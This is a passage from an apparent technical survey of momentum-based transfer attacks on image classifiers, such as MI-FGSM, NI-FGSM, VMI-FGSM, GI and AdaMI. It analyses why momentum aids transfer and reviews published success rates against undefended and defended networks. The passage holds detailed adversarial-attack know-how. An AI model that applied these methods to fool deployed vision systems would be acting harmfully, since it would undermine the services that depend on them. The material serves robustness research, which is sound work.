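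### Steadier directions and larger perturbations

Dong and colleagues suggested that momentum helps transfer partly because it steadies the direction of the attack, one of several explanations they offered. On Inception-v3, they found that successive perturbations had higher cosine similarity with MI-FGSM than with I-FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also found that momentum made the direction more stable.

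They suggested, more tentatively, that steadier directions may help because they make the L2 norm of the perturbation larger. With steps of ε/T, steadiness and size are closely linked. Suppose that a pixel's ten gradients were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Under I-FGSM, the pixel would end at a root-mean-square distance of 0.32ε from its original value. Under MI-FGSM with μ = 1, it would end at 0.74ε, because a running sum changes sign less often than its individual terms. The signs of the last two accumulated gradients would have a cosine similarity of about 0.80, compared with an average of zero for the signs of two separate gradients.

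So momentum would produce a steadier direction and a larger perturbation even if the gradients were pure noise. A higher cosine similarity is therefore what the formula predicts, and it doesn't show that a steadier direction is why the attack transfers. Early in a run, the gradients may in fact be nearly unrelated. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) measured cosine similarities near zero between gradients before momentum had built up.

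FGSM shows that neither explanation, steadiness or size, is sufficient on its own. Its single step of ε along the first gradient is the same as ten steps of ε/10 in that direction, so no attack could be steadier. The step also moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full budget, so the perturbation is as large as the limit allows. Yet FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on only 28.2 percent of images, compared with 48.8 percent for MI-FGSM.

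FGSM fails on the surrogate itself for more than a quarter of the images, but this does not fully explain its low transfer rate. Even if every image that fooled Inception-v4 had also fooled the surrogate, FGSM would have transferred on only 39 percent of the images that fooled the surrogate. MI-FGSM does better by the same calculation on all 12 pairs of undefended networks, although by less than one percentage point on one pair.

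Perturbation size could still explain much of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM, since I-FGSM finds a direction that works on the surrogate but may use less of the budget. To check, one could take I-FGSM's final perturbation, move every pixel to its limit in the direction it had already moved, and measure transfer again. If the success rate rose to MI-FGSM's level, size alone would explain the gap, but if it stayed well below, momentum must have found a better pattern of signs.

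The 2017 experiments with an L2 budget do not settle this. Each step had length ε/T, so the final perturbation could reach length ε only if all the steps pointed the same way. An attack whose steps vary less in direction therefore still ends with a larger perturbation. The experiments do confirm the comparison with FGSM. The one-step attack used the whole L2 budget and fooled held-out models on 43.5 percent of images on average, while the momentum attack fooled them on 75.4 percent with a perturbation that could not be longer.

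### Poor local maxima and the analogy with training

Dong and colleagues also proposed that momentum carries the attack past poor local maxima, meaning small regions near an image where the surrogate errs because of a quirk in its decision boundary that other models do not share. I-FGSM follows only the current gradient and can settle in such a region. Momentum might carry the attack through it, much as it overshot the peak in the one-dimensional example.

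This idea could be tested by adding small random noise to the final images and comparing how quickly the surrogate's loss falls as the noise grows. If I-FGSM ends in narrow regions and MI-FGSM in broad ones, the loss should fall faster for I-FGSM. Success rates on the surrogate cannot test the idea, because a perturbation in a narrow region still counts as a success.

A broader explanation is that crafting an attack resembles training a network. The perturbation corresponds to the network's weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the other models to the test data. In this analogy, an attack that transfers badly has overfitted the surrogate. If so, more iterations on one surrogate should eventually hurt transfer, and adding surrogates should help, just as more training data helps a network generalize.

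The results largely fit, since I-FGSM usually transferred worse than FGSM with a single surrogate, but with three it transferred better to all four held-out networks. The pattern is less consistent under an L2 budget. Even with six surrogates, the iterative attack without momentum did worse than the one-step attack on four of seven held-out models.

The analogy explains the benefit of ensembles better than the benefit of momentum. Dong and colleagues argue that momentum usually improves generalisation in training, but they also introduce it as a way to speed up gradient descent, and a faster optimiser could just as easily overfit sooner. The analogy gives no basis for predicting which effect would be stronger in an attack.

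*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) adds another explanation, based on interactions between parts of a perturbation. Two parts interact if the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. The paper proves that, on average, these interactions are no larger with momentum than in an ordinary multi-step attack. A perturbation whose parts work separately may depend less on the details of one network. The proof covers an attack that averages all past gradients, which corresponds to μ = 1, but steps along the average itself instead of its sign.

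### Looking ahead: NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM

The main successors to MI-FGSM kept its accumulated gradient and sign step but changed where the attack computes its gradients. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, took the analogy with training as their starting point and borrowed Nesterov momentum. Their attack, NI-FGSM, computes each gradient at a point further along the accumulated direction:

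x̃ = x + α · μ · g

NI-FGSM then normalises the gradient at the look-ahead point x̃, adds it to μ · g, and takes a sign step from x as before. Lin and colleagues expected the look-ahead to help the attack escape poor maxima faster. In their tests, NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of iterations, from 4 to 16.

Taken literally, the formula produces almost no look-ahead, because L1 normalisation makes the gradient's entries tiny, as in Li's warm-restart attack. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 values, so even after nine iterations x̃ would differ from x by less than a ten-thousandth of a colour level on average. A shift this small is unlikely to explain the reported gains. The experiments probably used a different scale, perhaps dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum. That change would affect NI-FGSM but not MI-FGSM,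 which uses only the sign of g. Anyone reimplementing NI-FGSM from its formula should therefore check the size of the look-ahead.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, questioned whether the accumulated gradient is the best direction for looking ahead. Their PI-FGSM uses only the gradient from the previous iteration:

x̃ = x + α · (previous gradient)

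The rest of the PI-FGSM update is the same as in NI-FGSM. The PI-FGSM paper argues that the accumulated gradient contains too much old information to describe the loss near the current point. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PI-FGSM gained 8 to 9 points over NI-FGSM on undefended models with the same number of gradient computations.

### Averaging nearby gradients: EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM

EMI-FGSM, from the same 2021 paper, looks both ahead and behind. At each iteration it takes 11 evenly spaced points on a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous iteration's average gradient:

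x̃ᵢ = x + cᵢ · (previous average gradient), with cᵢ from −7 to 7

It averages the gradients at these points, normalises the average and adds it to μ · g. Sampling along a line in the direction of the accumulated gradient instead gave considerably lower success rates. Random sampling around the image did worse on undefended models and slightly better on defended ones.

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, sampled the neighbourhood in all directions. Their VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient by a term V, which they call the gradient variance, although it is a difference between gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense:

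V(x) = average of ∇L over N random points near x, minus ∇L(x)

g ← μ · g + (∇L(x_t) + V(x_{t−1})) / ‖∇L(x_t) + V(x_{t−1})‖₁

The corrected gradient can be rearranged as the average gradient around the previous image plus the change in the gradient since then. If the gradient changes little between iterations, VMI-FGSM mostly follows the neighbourhood average. Wang and He used N = 20 and drew points up to 1.5ε (24 colour levels) away in each pixel value, so the neighbourhood was larger than the budget. Even a neighbourhood of 0.2ε improved transfer markedly.

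The table shows the published success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16, ten iterations and μ = 1. The VMI-FGSM row comes from Wang and He, and the other rows come from the enhanced-momentum paper.

| Attack | Gradients per iteration | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Defended Inception-v3 (ens3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 44.5% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 51.9% | 41.0% | 13.4% |
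| PI-FGSM | 1 | 60.2% | 49.0% | 14.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 72.7% | 59.5% | 20.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 71.7% | 60.2% | 32.8% |

In Wang and He's runs, MI-FGSM reached 43.6, 35.7 and 13.1 percent on these three models, close to the first row. All five attacks fooled the surrogate on every image. The comparisons use the same number of iterations for each attack but different amounts of computation, since ten iterations need about 210 gradients with VMI-FGSM and ten with MI-FGSM.

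The enhanced-momentum paper reports an average gain of 11.1 points for EMI-FGSM over NI-FGSM. That average includes the surrogate model, where neither attack could improve. Over the six other models, the average gain is 12.9 points.

These results offer some further evidence on why momentum helps. The large gains from EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM fit the idea that narrow features of the surrogate's loss trap I-FGSM, since averaging gradients over a neighbourhood smooths those features out. Momentum with μ = 1 also averages gradients, but only those at points the attack has visited. Averaging is not the whole explanation, because PI-FGSM uses no more gradients than MI-FGSM and still gained almost 16 points on Inception-v4. None of these comparisons equalises the L2 norm of the perturbations, so part of each gain could come from larger perturbations.

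The benefit of a better optimiser also depends on what else the attack does. Wang and He combined MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM with random resizing, small shifts and darker copies of the image, which correspond to data augmentation in the training analogy. These transformations raised MI-FGSM's success on Inception-v4 from 43.6 to 85.4 percent, a much larger gain than Nesterov momentum had produced. They also removed most of NI-FGSM's advantage over MI-FGSM. Across the 12 pairs of undefended networks, NI-FGSM finished between 2.4 points behind MI-FGSM and 2.3 points ahead. Against defended models it did worse in all 12 cases, by 2.6 to 7.3 points. Variance tuning still helped when combined with the transformations, raising MI-FGSM's success on the defended Inception-v3 in the table from 64.1 to 78.6 percent.

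## Long runs and retuned settings: when accumulated momentum hurts

MI-FGSM usually runs for ten iterations with a step of ε/10 and a decay factor of 1, and most later work on transfer attacks kept these settings. Studies that changed them found that they strongly affect how much momentum helps. In a long run, the accumulated gradient can make an attack weaker than it was after ten iterations.

### Fifty iterations instead of ten

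*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer attacks in a single codebase. Its standard L∞ test on ImageNet allows each pixel value to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7.65 colour levels, in steps of one level. It averaged success over 17 target models, three of them defended.

One experiment varied only the number of iterations, keeping the budget and step size fixed. Most of the attacks, including those that transform the input, target a network's internal features, or modify the surrogate, were nearly at their best at 50 iterations and then levelled off. But MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, PI-FGSM and the variance-tuned versions of the first two did best at ten iterations and became weaker after that.

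Success on the surrogate fell too, which overfitting alone would not explain, so the longer run had an optimisation problem.

### Why the attack cannot turn round

Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to over-accumulation of gradients, which can make the attack swing around the best point or get stuck at a poor one. A fixed step size contributes to this. With steps of one level, a pixel can travel 10 levels in ten steps, only slightly more than the budget of 7.65, but it can travel 50 levels in 50 steps. In the longer run, it may therefore reach its limit by the eighth iteration and stay there while MI-FGSM keeps adding gradients to its running total g.

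Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient points upwards for ten iterations and then downwards with the same strength. With μ = 1, the accumulated gradient g takes another ten iterations to return to zero, so the pixel does not start moving back until iteration 21. Crossing to the opposite limit takes 16 steps, so the pixel arrives at iteration 36, whereas plain sign steps would have taken it there by iteration 26. If the gradient reverses after iteration 25 or later, the momentum attack does not turn the pixel round within 50 iterations. Auto-PGD avoids this delay because its momentum depends on how far the pixel actually moved.

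A smaller step alone does not stop the swing. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the peak is at 0.3, the iterate swung between 0 and 0.75 with μ = 1 and steps of 0.25. With steps of 0.05, it still swings between 0 and 0.6, and each cycle takes 26 iterations instead of eight because more gradients accumulate before the iterate passes the peak.

A smaller step does change where a run of a given length ends. With μ = 1, dividing the step by five and running for five times as many iterations gives almost the same path. The accumulated gradient is about five times as large at each point, but the attack uses only its sign. Fifty steps of ε/50 therefore end near the same place as ten steps of ε/10, before the swing back becomes a problem.

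In their tests at 50 iterations, Zheng and colleagues gradually adapted the step size of MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, which brought success rates close to or above the ten-iteration level. Resetting the momentum to zero had a similar effect for CWA, a 2023 attack that combines momentum with several surrogates. A reset discards the accumulated gradients, so new gradients no longer have to cancel old ones. Li's warm-restart attack also resets the momentum at the start of each cosine cycle.

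A decay factor μ below 1 also limits the buildup of old gradients, but its effect depends on the length of the run. With μ = 0.9, the first gradient still has 39 percent of its original weight at the tenth iteration, but only 0.6 percent at the fiftieth. If an evaluator lengthens the run without changing μ, a smaller fraction of the path therefore has much influence on the final updates.

### A long run in which momentum helped

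Long runs and momentum can work well together under other conditions. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual goal. Its attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, changing an image so much that people can hardly recognise it while the network still assigns it to the original class. The attack succeeds if the network's answer stays correct.

They tested four versions on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images, 250 iterations and a decay factor of 0.8. Two versions used sign steps. The other two divided the gradient, or the accumulated gradient, by its L2 norm, which preserves the relative sizes of its entries. At a perturbation size of 80 colour levels, the approximate success rates on Inception-v3 were:

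| Step | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 81% | 91% |
| L2-normalised step | 65% | 87% |

Momentum added about 10 points with the sign step and 22 without it. In a separate test at the same perturbation size, success on Inception-v3 rose as the number of iterations grew from 50 to 400.

Two differences from MI-FGSM could explain why the long run did no harm. With μ = 0.8, a gradient keeps only 11 percent of its weight after ten more iterations, so old gradients soon lose their influence. The attack also has no upper limit on the perturbation, so the accumulated gradient does not keep growing at a pixel that projection holds in place. However, the results are only weak evidence about ordinary transfer attacks, because this attack hardly transferred. With large perturbations, other networks recognised fewer than 5 percent of the images.

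### Retuning seven attacks

Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, tested how sensitive seven transfer attacks are to their settings. They used VGG-16 as the surrogate and 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/255. They averaged the attacks' success over other networks, including two transformers, which differ considerably from VGG-16 in design.

The first sweep ran from 1 to 20 iterations. I-FGSM transferred less well as iterations increased, while the momentum attacks improved at first. GIMI-FGSM, a version of MI-FGSM that builds up momentum in a trial run, peaked at five iterations. VMI-FGSM, the variance-tuned attack, improved throughout.

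That last result appears to contradict *BlackboxBench*, where VMI-FGSM did best at ten iterations. A likely reason is the step size, which Zheng and colleagues kept fixed. Zhang and colleagues treat a one-iteration run as FGSM, which suggests that they set the step size to ε/T. If so, their longer runs covered the same total distance in smaller steps. The surrogates and budgets also differed, so the comparison cannot establish that step size caused the disagreement.

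The second sweep multiplied the usual step of ε/T by factors from 0.8 to 1.2. Larger steps helped several momentum attacks, perhaps partly because larger steps use more of the budget. With a step 1.2 times as large, a pixel that takes one of its ten steps the wrong way ends at 0.96ε instead of 0.8ε. Larger steps hurt PI-FGSM, which in this study is a patch-wise attack that passes the clipped part of a pixel's change on to its neighbours, not the look-ahead attack of the same name described earlier.

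In the third sweep, the decay factor ranged from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and values of 1.0 or 1.2 worked best. This agrees with the peak near 1 that Dong and colleagues found in 2017. The best value probably applies only to short runs. With μ = 1.2, the first gradient has about five times the weight of the last after ten iterations and about 7,600 times after 50.

Zhang and colleagues also report each attack's average success at its best settings:

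| Attack | Default settings | Best settings | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 51.6% | 15.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 56.7% | 1.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 58.6% | 1.2 |
| PI-FGSM (patch-wise) | 60.2% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| GIMI-FGSM | 60.7% | 61.7% | 1.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 67.1% | 2.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5% | 73.8% | 4.3 |

MI-FGSM led I-FGSM by 19.5 points at the default settings but by only 5.1 after tuning, so most of the usual gap comes from running I-FGSM for too long.

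This also bears on whether momentum helps mainly by producing larger perturbations. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used two steps for I-FGSM. If a pixel's gradients were pure noise, two steps of ε/2 would leave it at a root-mean-square distance of 0.71ε from its original value, close to the 0.74ε calculated earlier for MI-FGSM. If the best I-FGSM result in the table also came from two steps, the two attacks transferred similarly well when their perturbations were probably similar in size. The remaining five-point gap could reflect a better direction.

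The separate test ran five attacks on 100 images against Google's image-recognition service. Average success was 23.6 percent at the default settings, and tuning raised it by 11.6 percentage points. The best settings differed widely between attacks. MI-FGSM worked best with five iterations and μ = 1.2, while VMI-FGSM worked best with 32 iterations and μ = 1. Comparing every attack at ten iterations can therefore favour attacks that work best at about that number.

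### Large steps first

Zhang and colleagues also tried step sizes that fall during the run but still add up to ε. White-box attacks shrink the step to refine a solution, but Zhang and colleagues used large early steps to give gradients near the clean image more influence. Because I-FGSM transfers worse in longer runs, they suspected that these gradients transfer best.

Of the logarithmic, linear, exponential and power-law schedules tested, the exponential one falls fastest. Over ten iterations, its first step is 0.63ε, its second is 0.23ε, and the last five add up to less than 0.01ε. The first step is larger than all the others together, so later gradients can reduce a pixel's change but never reverse its sign. The perturbation therefore has the same signs as FGSM's, although the sizes differ. The power-law schedule, with steps proportional to 1/t^0.6, falls from 0.22ε to 0.06ε, more gently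 after its first few steps.

These are the average success rates at the default settings with VGG-16 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Constant | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential | Power-law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 35.9% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| PI-FGSM (patch-wise) | 60.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 52.1% | 56.1% |
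| GIMI-FGSM | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.9% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5% | 73.9% | 70.3% | 71.1% | 69.7% |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that scheduled steps consistently improve transfer is true only if one picks a suitable schedule for each attack. In their table, 21 of the 28 combinations of attack and schedule beat the constant step, and the other seven did worse, by up to 8.1 points. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the logarithmic and linear schedules improved all five attacks tested, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The exponential schedule helped three and hurt two, and the power-law schedule hurt four.

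Part of the gain also disappears when the constant-step attack has good settings. The logarithmic schedule raised VMI-FGSM by 4.4 points at the defaults, but by only 0.3 points when both versions used their best settings. MI-FGSM kept more of its gain, still improving by 3.2 points with the exponential schedule.

Another experiment gave stronger support to the idea that nearby gradients transfer better. Zhang and colleagues computed the gradients on a second copy of the image, called a dual example, which starts from a random perturbation and takes small steps at first and larger ones later. The attack uses those gradients to change the real image.

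Using one dual example with constant steps raised I-FGSM from 36.1 to 48.9 percent but MI-FGSM by only half a point. Averaging gradients over several dual examples raised I-FGSM to 62.3 percent and MI-FGSM to 65.5. Momentum's lead over I-FGSM fell to 3.2 points when each step used gradients averaged around the clean image. This suggests that momentum works partly by averaging gradients from that region. The gain requires more computation, because each additional dual example needs its own gradient at every iteration.

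### Building up momentum before the attack

MI-FGSM's first step depends on a single gradient, and only later steps benefit from an average. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* describes global momentum initialisation (GI), which fills the accumulated gradient before the attack begins. GI first runs MI-FGSM for five exploratory iterations with steps ten times the usual size. It then discards the perturbed image, keeps the accumulated gradient, and runs the normal ten iterations from the clean image.

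With a normal step of ε/10, each exploratory step is as large as the whole budget ε, so the first one reaches the same point as FGSM. The trial run therefore samples gradients much farther from the image than the first few steps of MI-FGSM would.

The 2022 study tested GI on the same kind of setup as the original MI-FGSM experiments, with four undefended surrogates. For transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, success rose from 44.4 to 54.1 percent. GI raised MI-FGSM's success by an average of 11.8 points over all 12 pairs of undefended networks, but by only 0.5 points against defended models.

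GI grew out of the observation that the direction of the accumulated gradient is less consistent early in an MI-FGSM run than later. The cosine similarity between iterations one and three was nearly 0.3 lower than between iterations eight and ten. With GI, the gap was below 0.1. The paper calls the weak early agreement "gradient elimination" and argues that it limits transfer.

But, as with MI-FGSM's steadier direction, unrelated noise in place of every gradient would give almost the same figures. In high dimensions, the cosine similarity between a sum of m independent random vectors and the same sum continued to n vectors is about √(m/n). This is 0.58 for iterations one and three and 0.89 for eight and ten, a difference of 0.32. Adding five gradients at the start changes these pairs to six and eight, and 13 and 15, which reduces the difference to 0.06. The improved consistency therefore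 does not show that the trial run finds a better direction. The improved consistency would also make the perturbation somewhat larger. In the pure-noise model, the root-mean-square change rises from 0.74ε to 0.83ε.

Zhang and colleagues changed where the initial gradients come from. Their random global initialisation (RGI) starts from five random points around the clean image and averages the momentum collected there. The table gives average success with VGG-16 as the surrogate and default settings:

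| Attack | No initialisation | GI | RGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 60.7% | 64.4% |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 56.9% | 64.8% |
| PI-FGSM (patch-wise) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5% | 70.6% | 78.1% |

Here, GI raised MI-FGSM's success rate by 5.1 points but slightly lowered NI-FGSM's, whereas the 2022 study found that GI raised NI-FGSM's by about 10 points between undefended networks. RGI raised the success rates of all five attacks by 7.4 to 9.4 points. It also improved all five when the surrogate was ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 or a vision transformer (ViT).

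For MI-FGSM, GI needs 15 gradients instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues say RGI also adds around 50 percent more computation, which matches one gradient at each of the five random points. Their tuned results allow a rough comparison at equal computation. The best result for plain MI-FGSM was 56.7 percent, in a sweep that included runs of up to 20 iterations. With 15 gradients, GI reached 60.7 percent and RGI reached 64.4. Using the extra gradients for initialisation therefore added about four points with GI and nearly eight with RGI, while lengthening the run added almost nothing.

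### Comparing attacks at equal running time

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and criticised the common practice of comparing transfer attacks at an equal number of iterations, because an attacker wants the highest success rate within a given time. When they compared attacks by time instead, some could run for more iterations and achieved higher success rates.

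This objection applies to the published results for momentum attacks, since VMI-FGSM needs about 21 times as many gradients per iteration as MI-FGSM. But giving MI-FGSM 21 times as many iterations would not make the comparison fair if its performance peaks after five or ten iterations. A better test would give each attack the same amount of time and let it use that time however works best, including on trial runs, random starts and several surrogates.

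The GI study contains one comparison of this kind, between MI-FGSM with GI and VMI-FGSM. Both attacks used random resizing, small shifts and darker copies of the image, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Across seven models, including the surrogate, MI-FGSM with GI averaged a success rate of 81.3 percent and VMI-FGSM 81.7 percent, but the GI version took less than a tenth of the time. It did better on the three undefended networks other than the surrogate, by 4.9 to 6.1 points, and worse on the three defended ones, by 2.4 to 9.3 points. The faster attack is therefore a good substitute against undefended networks but not against these defences.

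### Input transformations and random gradients

Momentum remains part of many transfer attacks, but it is no longer the main source of their strength. In *BlackboxBench*, the strongest untargeted attack was SIA, which applies several different transformations to one image before computing the gradient. Zheng and colleagues also tested 98 pairs of attacks. The best pair had an average success rate of 78.5 percent and combined SIA with a method Dong and colleagues used in 2017, which averages class scores over several surrogates.

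Zhang and colleagues give a more direct comparison with two newer surrogates. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image, while SSA randomly changes the image's frequency components, which range from broad shapes to fine detail.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 as surrogate | ViT as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 79.7% | 66.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| MI-FGSM with RGI | 88.8% | 75.3% |
| DIM | 90.1% | 75.2% |
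| SSA | 93.0% | 77.4% |

DIM and SSA beat plain MI-FGSM by 9 to 13 points. RGI closes most of that gap, so a good starting momentum can help nearly as much as a simple transformation. But TIM, which smooths the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, did worse than MI-FGSM on both surrogates, with success rates of 77.6 and 57.1 percent. The attacks also use different amounts of computation, because some transformation attacks average gradients over several copies of the image.

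Random transformations give momentum an additional role. The gradient from one transformed copy is the average gradient over all possible transformations plus noise from that draw. Averaging the gradients from n independent copies divides the mean square of the noise by n. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of copies from one to 20 and found that it mattered greatly for SSA and two other attacks that change the image strongly, but little for DIM, whose changes are small.

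Momentum averages out the same noise without extra gradients, because each iteration uses a new random draw. If the average gradient stayed the same from one iteration to the next, momentum with μ = 0.8 would eventually reduce the noise as much as averaging nine draws, and μ = 0.9 as much as averaging 19. With μ = 1, the equivalent number of draws would keep growing throughout the run.

The average gradient changes as the image moves, so momentum with a long memory also includes directions that were right only for earlier points. The best decay factor balances this error against the noise. Averaging gradients over several copies of the current image avoids the error but takes more computation. It also helps from the first iteration, when momentum has no earlier gradients to average.

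GI fits this account because it supplies gradients at the start, when momentum has accumulated the fewest. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, GI alone raised MI-FGSM's success against the three defended models by an average of 0.5 points. When the attack also used random resizing, shifts and darker copies, GI raised it by 8.6 points. Part of the larger gain may come from averaging out noise from the transformations, but defended models also leave more room for improvement once the basic attack is strong enough to affect them.

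## AdaMI and MDCS: replacing the sign step to obtain convergence

Nearly all the transfer attacks described so far take sign steps. Several recent attacks replace the sign with a rescaled gradient, because optimisation theory can then guarantee convergence under certain assumptions. Two of them, AdaMI (December 2025) and MDCS (February 2026), use such steps in MI-FGSM and its successors, aiming to make transfer attacks more stable and more successful.

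### A sign step is a rescaled gradient step

The sign of a nonzero number is the number divided by its absolute value. For a pixel whose gradient entry is gᵢ, a sign step of size α is therefore

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

The sign step is an ordinary gradient step with a multiplier of α/|gᵢ|, which grows as the gradient shrinks. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with steps of 0.25, the multiplier is about 0.42 at x = 0 and 2.5 at x = 0.25, close to the peak. A multiplier of 1 is enough to make gradient ascent oscillate on that function.

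The same holds for MI-FGSM, with the accumulated gradient in place of gᵢ. *The Power of Decaying Steps* plots the multiplier for one randomly chosen coordinate, and the plot shows no downward trend under either I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Standard convergence proofs require the multiplier to shrink.

The growing multiplier matters only for pixels whose best value lies strictly inside the budget. If the loss keeps rising up to a pixel's limit, the gradient there may not be small, and the projection keeps the pixel at that limit regardless of the multiplier.

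### Why sign steps can fail on a simple function

Karimireddy and colleagues showed in 2019 that sign methods can fail to reach the optimum even on convex problems. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives that result as a reason to replace the sign step. Convex functions are the easy case for minimisation because they have no false minima. An attack maximises, so the equivalent easy case is a concave function.

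The concave function J(a, b) = −2|a − b| − |a + b| has its peak at a = b = 0. If an attack starts at (0.5, 0.3), the gradient is (−3, 1), so a sign step lowers a and raises b by the same amount. If the step crosses the line a = b, the gradient becomes (1, −3), and the next sign step does the reverse. The sum a + b stays at 0.8, so the attack cannot reach the peak unless it lands exactly on the line.

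Shrinking the step doesn't solve this problem, because the iterate then settles near (0.4, 0.4). Steps along the true gradient keep the difference in size between −3 and 1, which the sign discards. Every such step therefore lowers the sum, and the iterate reaches the peak if the steps shrink slowly enough.

The example depends on the sharp ridge at a = b. On a smooth function, both gradient entries would have the same sign in a narrow strip around the ridge, and small sign steps could follow it. Convergence proofs for sign methods therefore assume smoothness, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* points out. Networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, have many such kinks.

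Random gradients cause a different failure. Suppose an attack transforms the image at random before each gradient calculation, and a pixel's gradient is 5 in one draw out of five and −1 in the other four. The average gradient is 0.2, so the pixel should move up, but four sign steps out of five move it down. Momentum helps because it averages gradients before the attack takes the sign.

### From Adam to adaptive momentum

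From 2020 on, several attacks borrowed step-size rules from neural network training. Ada-FGSM (Shi and colleagues, 2020) adapts one step size for the whole image. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (Zou and colleagues) uses a version of Adam, which sets a separate step size for each pixel.

Adam divides its momentum by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. If both use only the current gradient g, this becomes g/√(g²), which is the sign of g. The sign step is therefore a special case of Adam, and giving past gradients more weight produces a family of attacks that no longer discard gradient sizes. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) drew this connection between sign attacks and adaptive methods.

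AdaGrad, an older training method, has the simplest convergence argument. It combines a step of α/√t with a plain average of all past squared gradients:

(α/√t) / √((g₁² + … + g_t²)/t) = α / √(g₁² + … + g_t²)

The sum under the root can only grow, so the multiplier for each pixel can only shrink.

Long and colleagues based their attack, AdaMSI-FGM, on this rule and added a fraction of the last move as momentum. The fraction depends on the L1 norms of the two latest gradients and on a factor λ between 0 and 1, so the user need not choose a momentum schedule. For convex problems, they proved that the total shortfall from the optimum over T iterations grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. The theorem uses a step size that falls at least as fast as 1/√t, but the experiments used a constant one.

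AdaMSI-FGM beat PGD and AutoAttack by 2 to 17.8 percentage points in transfer between eight undefended networks, but neither was designed for transfer. It did better than MI-FGSM on six of 12 pairs of undefended networks, tied on one and did worse on five, averaging 0.7 points lower over all 12. It did worst with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, trailing by 3.8 to 6.1 points. Against defended models it did better in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.4 points.

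Its success rate on the surrogate was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than MI-FGSM's in all four cases. This is surprising for a method meant to optimise better, since both attacks are designed to raise the surrogate's loss.

### AdaMI: a running average of squared momentum

AdaMI keeps MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient g and divides it by a running average of its own past size:

v ← β · v + (1 − β) · g²

x ← P(x + α_t · g/√v)

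The operations apply to each pixel separately, and a tiny constant added to v prevents division by zero. With β = 0, the attack is MI-FGSM. AdaMI averages squared momentum where Adam averages squared gradients. AdaMI-G, a variant that averaged squared gradients, transferred slightly less well and changed the images more visibly.

The printed algorithm starts v at zero and, unlike Adam, does not correct for this. At the first iteration, v is only (1 − β) · g², so the step is α/√(1 − β), which is more than three times the base step when β = 0.9. AdaMI's early steps can therefore be larger than MI-FGSM's even when both attacks use the same α, which makes it harder to attribute any gain to convergence.

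The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-34 as the surrogate, ε = 8/255 and ten iterations. The table gives the average success rate over seven other undefended networks, calculated from the published results. VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM are the gradient-averaging attacks described earlier. PGN and NCS are newer attacks that search for flat regions of high loss, which should depend less on the details of any one network.

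| Base attack | Original | With AdaMI's rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| EMI-FGSM | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| PGN | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| NCS | 52.3% | 54.3% |

The gains are consistent but small, at 0.4 to 2.1 points. On Inception-v3, AdaMI raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 36.8 to 38.4 percent. The largest gains came in a separate test on Chinese traffic signs, where transfer from ResNet-34 to VGG-16 rose from 23.9 to 32.3 percent for MI-FGSM and from 32.7 to 41.5 percent for NCS. Transfer to ResNet-101 rose by only 1.3 and 2.7 points, respectively.

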